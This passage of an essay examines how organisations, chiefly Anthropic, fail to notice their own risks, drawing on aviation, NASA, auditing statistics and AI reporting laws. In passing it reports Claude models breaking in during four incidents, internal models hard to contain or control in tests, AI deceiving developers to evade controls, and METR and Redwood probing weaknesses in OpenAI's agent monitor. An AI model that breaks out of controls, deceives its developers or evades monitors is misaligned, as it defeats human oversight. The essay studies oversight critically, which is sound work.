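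The other reviewer was Claude, one of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft omitted or misrepresented anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began by acknowledging the conflict of interest. Claude described the section as candid and largely faithful, but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". The argument relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, and that mechanism had repeatedly failed. Anthropic had also redacted the entire account of an incident that Claude judged among the most informative about how the company's models behave.

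Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it released the report anyway. This is a small piece of evidence for production pressure, and it is better evidence than an analogy with NASA because it concerns a real deadline and a known weakness. Anthropic also knowingly kept the redacted incident from the public, but the people in charge knew about it, so the redaction cannot have distorted their own view of the risk.

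### Employees who say they are worried

Claude's review also found that the decision to raise the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Disagreement at both leading companies seems to have grown since then. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

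Neither company's answer was a denial. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The fears that Anthropic's employees shared with reporters fit poorly with the theory of collective denial. Bénabou's model predicts that the people with the most to lose will be the most optimistic, and these employees had a lot to lose because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Their speaking out also does not look like the organisational silence that Morrison and Milliken describe. However, people who talk to reporters may be unusually worried, and we cannot infer from their fears what the executives believe.

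The employees' behaviour fits none of the four explanations well. If Axios is right, they know about the danger, talk about it and don't see it as normal, yet most of them presumably still go to work. They may believe that a rival would build the same models if they stopped. In that case the company's internal risk model could be fairly accurate, and the problem would be how competition leads people to act on it. The FAA was in a similar position when it let the 737 MAX keep flying even though it had an estimate of 15 future crashes.

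### Companies that disclose less

Anthropic made most of the errors described here, and we know about them largely because it published them. Counting disclosed errors would make Anthropic look like the worst-run company in the industry, just as counting reported mistakes made Edmondson's best-led hospital units look the most dangerous. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

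Anthropic's disclosures show that it was wrong about its own risk several times in one year. They also show that it can find such errors and correct its published estimates, which NASA's managers did not do before Challenger. But it often needed outside prompting to find them. A tip exposed the contractors' misuse of Mythos Preview, OpenAI's accident led to the search for break-ins, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only because METR was about to receive the transcripts.

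Anthropic says it publishes these failures partly so that other developers will check for the same ones. A rival that has announced nothing may never have checked its contractors' platforms, or it may have checked, found the filters working and seen little reason to say so.

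## Which arrangements let an organisation discover what it has missed

If the owner of the bus company suspects that the maintenance reports are too good, the right response depends on what has gone wrong. If the depot manager is hiding faults, the mechanics need a safe way to report them directly to the owner. A direct channel will not help if the mechanics have come to see light corrosion as normal, because they will not think to report it. In that case, the owner needs a corrosion limit that is set outside the depot and that nobody inside it can relax.

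If the owner of a bus company would rather not know about faults, it helps for the owner to promise in advance to cancel the route of any bus that fails inspection. In Bénabou's model, the partners likewise agree to protect dissenters only before any bad news arrives. If the mechanics' torch cannot reach the corrosion, the owner needs a test that the inspection could fail, such as sending in a bus with a known fault to see whether the mechanics find it.

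Planting faults for inspectors to find can show how many they miss. In 2015 American government testers got fake weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. But these tests measure only how well inspectors find the kinds of fault that were planted, and the person planting them has to think of the kinds that matter.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

With two separate searches, an organisation can estimate how many problems neither has found. Suppose a company's staff report 20 problems in a year, and auditors who have not seen those reports find 25. Five problems are on both lists. The staff therefore caught 5 of the auditors' 25, or a fifth. If they also caught a fifth of all problems, and that fifth came to 20, there must be about 100. The general formula is

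*N* = (*a* × *b*)/*m*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of problems on the two lists and *m* is the number they share. Here the lists contain 40 different problems between them, so about 60 remain unknown. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. Three shared problems would have given a total of 167, and eight would have given 63.

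The estimate can also be badly wrong if the same findings are hidden from both searches. Suppose the company has 200 problems, but managers conceal half of them from staff and auditors alike by leaving one site off every list. Among the other 100, the staff still find 20 and the auditors 25, with 5 found by both, so the formula still gives 100. The staff appear to have caught a fifth of the problems when they have caught only a tenth.

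Even without concealment, the estimate will be too low if both searches find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones. The error is larger if auditors start from the company's own incident log, because their list will then mostly repeat the log and make it look nearly complete. The estimate can also be too high, for example if auditors visit only the sites that report little. But hiding findings from both searches always lowers it, so a director who suspects concealment should treat it as a minimum.

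Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models found three incidents, and its last and widest search found four, including those three. The formula estimates a total of 3 × 4/3 = 4 incidents, which suggests that none are missing. But Anthropic used its own AI models in both searches, so both could have missed the same incidents.

### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

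The FAA started a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report and sometimes phone the author for details. They then send the author back the part of the form with their name on it, remove other identifying details and add a selection of reports to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

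The FAA does not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. When it learns of a violation in some other way, it records the violation but waives the fine or suspension if the person acted inadvertently, filed a report within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. People now file roughly 100,000 reports a year and have filed more than two million in all.

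Limited immunity gives people a selfish reason to report, which probably explains much of this volume. It also skews the reports towards mistakes for which someone could lose a licence. People are less likely to report work that seems normal to them, like the greasing of Alaska's jackscrews. American airlines became much safer over these decades, but they also gained better aircraft, training and collision alarms, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed.

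An organisation can collect findings without using them. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide by a European association of safety researchers, divides learning into five steps: reporting, analysing, planning a correction, making it, and checking that it worked. An organisation that misses any of these steps does not learn effectively.

An organisation can have access to data that reveals a risk and still fail to learn from it. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined data to which the FAA already had access and counted 15,214 occasions since October 2021 on which an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had been less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically.

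### Investigators and engineers outside the chain of command

The NTSB can publish such a count because it does not answer to the FAA. It was part of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, until Congress made it fully independent in 1975. It has since criticised the FAA in many investigations, including the one into the Alaska Airlines crash.

The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. US law keeps its conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. The NTSB needs their help because the manufacturer usually understands a failed part best. But the manufacturer is also likely to be sued, which gives its engineers a reason to steer the investigation. Another weakness is that the NTSB mostly investigates after an accident.

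After Columbia, the accident board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority that could act before a launch. It would control technical requirements and all waivers of them, get its funding directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint on Challenger's boosters himself. NASA set up a version of this authority and later reorganised it so that engineers at each centre could object without going through programme managers.

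The decision to launch a shuttle in July 2006 was a serious test of the arrangement. Foam could still break off some parts of the fuel tank, and both the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would add to schedule pressure later. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, and the shuttle returned safely.

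The reform gave the objection a reliable route to the top, which was an improvement on 1986, when the officials who could have stopped the Challenger launch did not know that anyone had objected. But it left the administrator, Griffin, free to reject the objection. The shuttle's safe return is weak evidence that he was right to do so, because even a very dangerous shuttle would usually have come back.

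### Reporting and whistleblower laws for AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

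Most kinds of critical incident involve actual harm, such as a death caused by the loss of control of a model. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. Most other near misses fall outside the definition. Claude's four break-ins would probably not have counted, since nothing suggests they hurt anyone. Aviation's reporting system, by contrast, was built largely to collect near misses.

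SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities or their own managers of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it would not protect a contractor who noticed that the filters on Anthropic's platforms were off. The larger companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Every quarter, they must pass reports to directors and officers, except any officer whom a report accuses. The channel is independent in the sense used here, though the company still runs it.

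Another provision could help detect normalisation of deviance. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification. Over several years this should produce the dated series of revisions needed for the test that Barkett and colleagues propose.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that has sincerely lost track of its own risk may therefore be able to reassure the public without breaking this rule.

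The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable general-purpose models and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have also protected people who report breaches of the act. The rules cover current staff, former employees and contractors, all of whom can report directly to the authorities. But they protect reports about breaches of law, so an employee who reports a danger that involves no breach may have less protection than in California.

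### METR's access to Anthropic

Companies can report only the incidents they notice. In 2026 Anthropic went further than these laws require and let METR examine its internal records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its own models, mostly to analyse the data.

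METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The company also dropped one planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have shown how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

Anthropic could not veto the findings, but it could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This information matters a great deal for judging how far AI could speed up its own development.

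Some outside reviews involve less secrecy than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the removals noted in the report.

On 15 October, while the longer assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require the removal of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them publish their evidence and conclusions.

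Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess. Job prospects and access to companies could also influence evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny, a member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Still, METR (2026) had publicly criticised Anthropic's February staff survey.

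The redactions led to a dispute with the British parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to ask Anthropic why it had removed material from METR's report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White would not give the committee either the omitted material or the full report, saying the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote.

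The company's worry about rivals is reasonable, since publishing ways to build AI faster could make the race more dangerous. But a parliamentary committee could read the material in private, so the worry is a stronger reason to withhold it from the public than from the committee. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but thinks the US Congress should use its legal powers to obtain the full version.

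Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that standards for measuring AI risk cannot develop while everyone has to rely on evaluators' private judgement. An accountant can verify a company's books because there are settled rules for keeping them, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If evaluators all share a mistaken method, nobody outside can see enough to correct it.

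Redaction harms Anthropic's own understanding less than the public's, because its leaders can read the redacted material. METR gives those leaders a second search for problems that does not go through the managers it might embarrass. The value of that search depends on how freely METR can choose where to look, so Anthropic's power to refuse METR's requests or drop a check may matter more than its power to redact.

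METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this.

### Does liability teach companies not to look?

Supporters of liability argue that companies will keep burying findings unless concealment costs more than disclosure. Critics reply that courts punish companies mainly for what their own documents show they knew, so companies are safer knowing less. An example with invented figures shows how both can be right.

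Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its product is harmful. It can find out cheaply, and a repair would cost $50 million. If the company finds harm and hides the finding, it expects to pay $100 million in damages. If the product is harmful but the company never checked, it expects to pay only $30 million, because nobody can prove that it knew.

A company that checks its product and finds it harmful will repair it, because repair costs $50 million and concealment costs $100 million. With a 20% chance of harm, checking costs an average of $10 million and not checking costs $6 million, so the company does not check. Doubling the penalty for concealment changes nothing, because a company that does not check has nothing to conceal. The company would check if the cost of ignorance rose to $60 million, which would raise the average cost of not checking to $12 million. It would also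 check if leniency cut the cost of dealing with a reported fault to $25 million, which would lower the average cost of checking to $5 million.

Meta's behaviour partly fits the critics' view. Its former researchers say that lawyers took much tighter control of research after the 2021 leak, and the juries that found against the company in March 2026 had seen much of its research. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said research teams had once worked with relative freedom but no longer seemed to. Boland left the company in 2020, so he did not see the change from inside. TechDefused adds that some technology companies have cut their internal safety research teams and restricted access for outside academics. Some of those cuts may have been meant only to save money.

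The verdicts are too recent to have measurably affected research. Most of the alleged changes at Meta followed the leak, and a law that protects whistleblowers could lead to more leaks.

General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer the company hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Fear of lawsuits had made it harder for General Motors to keep track of the fault.

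One proposed solution is *legal privilege*, which lets a company withhold certain documents from a court. A company whose safety audits were privileged could look for problems without creating evidence for its opponents to use. In the 1990s more than 20 American states tried privilege or immunity from penalties for environmental audits. A 1998 survey of factories by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that these laws led to more auditing. This is only modest evidence against privilege, because federal prosecutors did not have to respect the state laws and companies may not have felt well protected.

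Legal privilege also hides the finding, as it did for years with parts of the 2023 chat at Meta. The kind of immunity pilots receive encourages honesty while hiding less information, because it lowers the penalty for the person who reports a mistake, but the mistake is still recorded in a database that anyone can read.

Immunity seems to work less well for companies than for pilots. *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers* (Etienne, 2010) reviews research on a US Environmental Protection Agency policy that treats companies more leniently if they find, report and correct their own violations. Most reported violations were minor, and companies seemed to report them partly to build trust and keep inspectors away. The policy did not cover more serious events. In Britain, where companies have a legal duty to report accidents and dangerous incidents, two reviews found that they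 under-reported most kinds of event except deaths. Some companies complained that the rules were too complicated, or feared that honest reports would put them at a disadvantage when bidding for contracts.

Etienne doubts that organisations decide whether to report incidents simply by weighing the penalties, and studied one such decision in detail at a French chemical plant. The plant was in the country's most hazardous category and sometimes did more than the rules required, but it did not report two production incidents to its regulator. Severe penalties were rare in France, where the authorities suspended production 96 times in 2007 across about 51,000 licensed industrial sites. The plant's managers still wanted to understand what had gone wrong. They told a team of visiting researchers about both incidents and asked its head to look into the technical causes.
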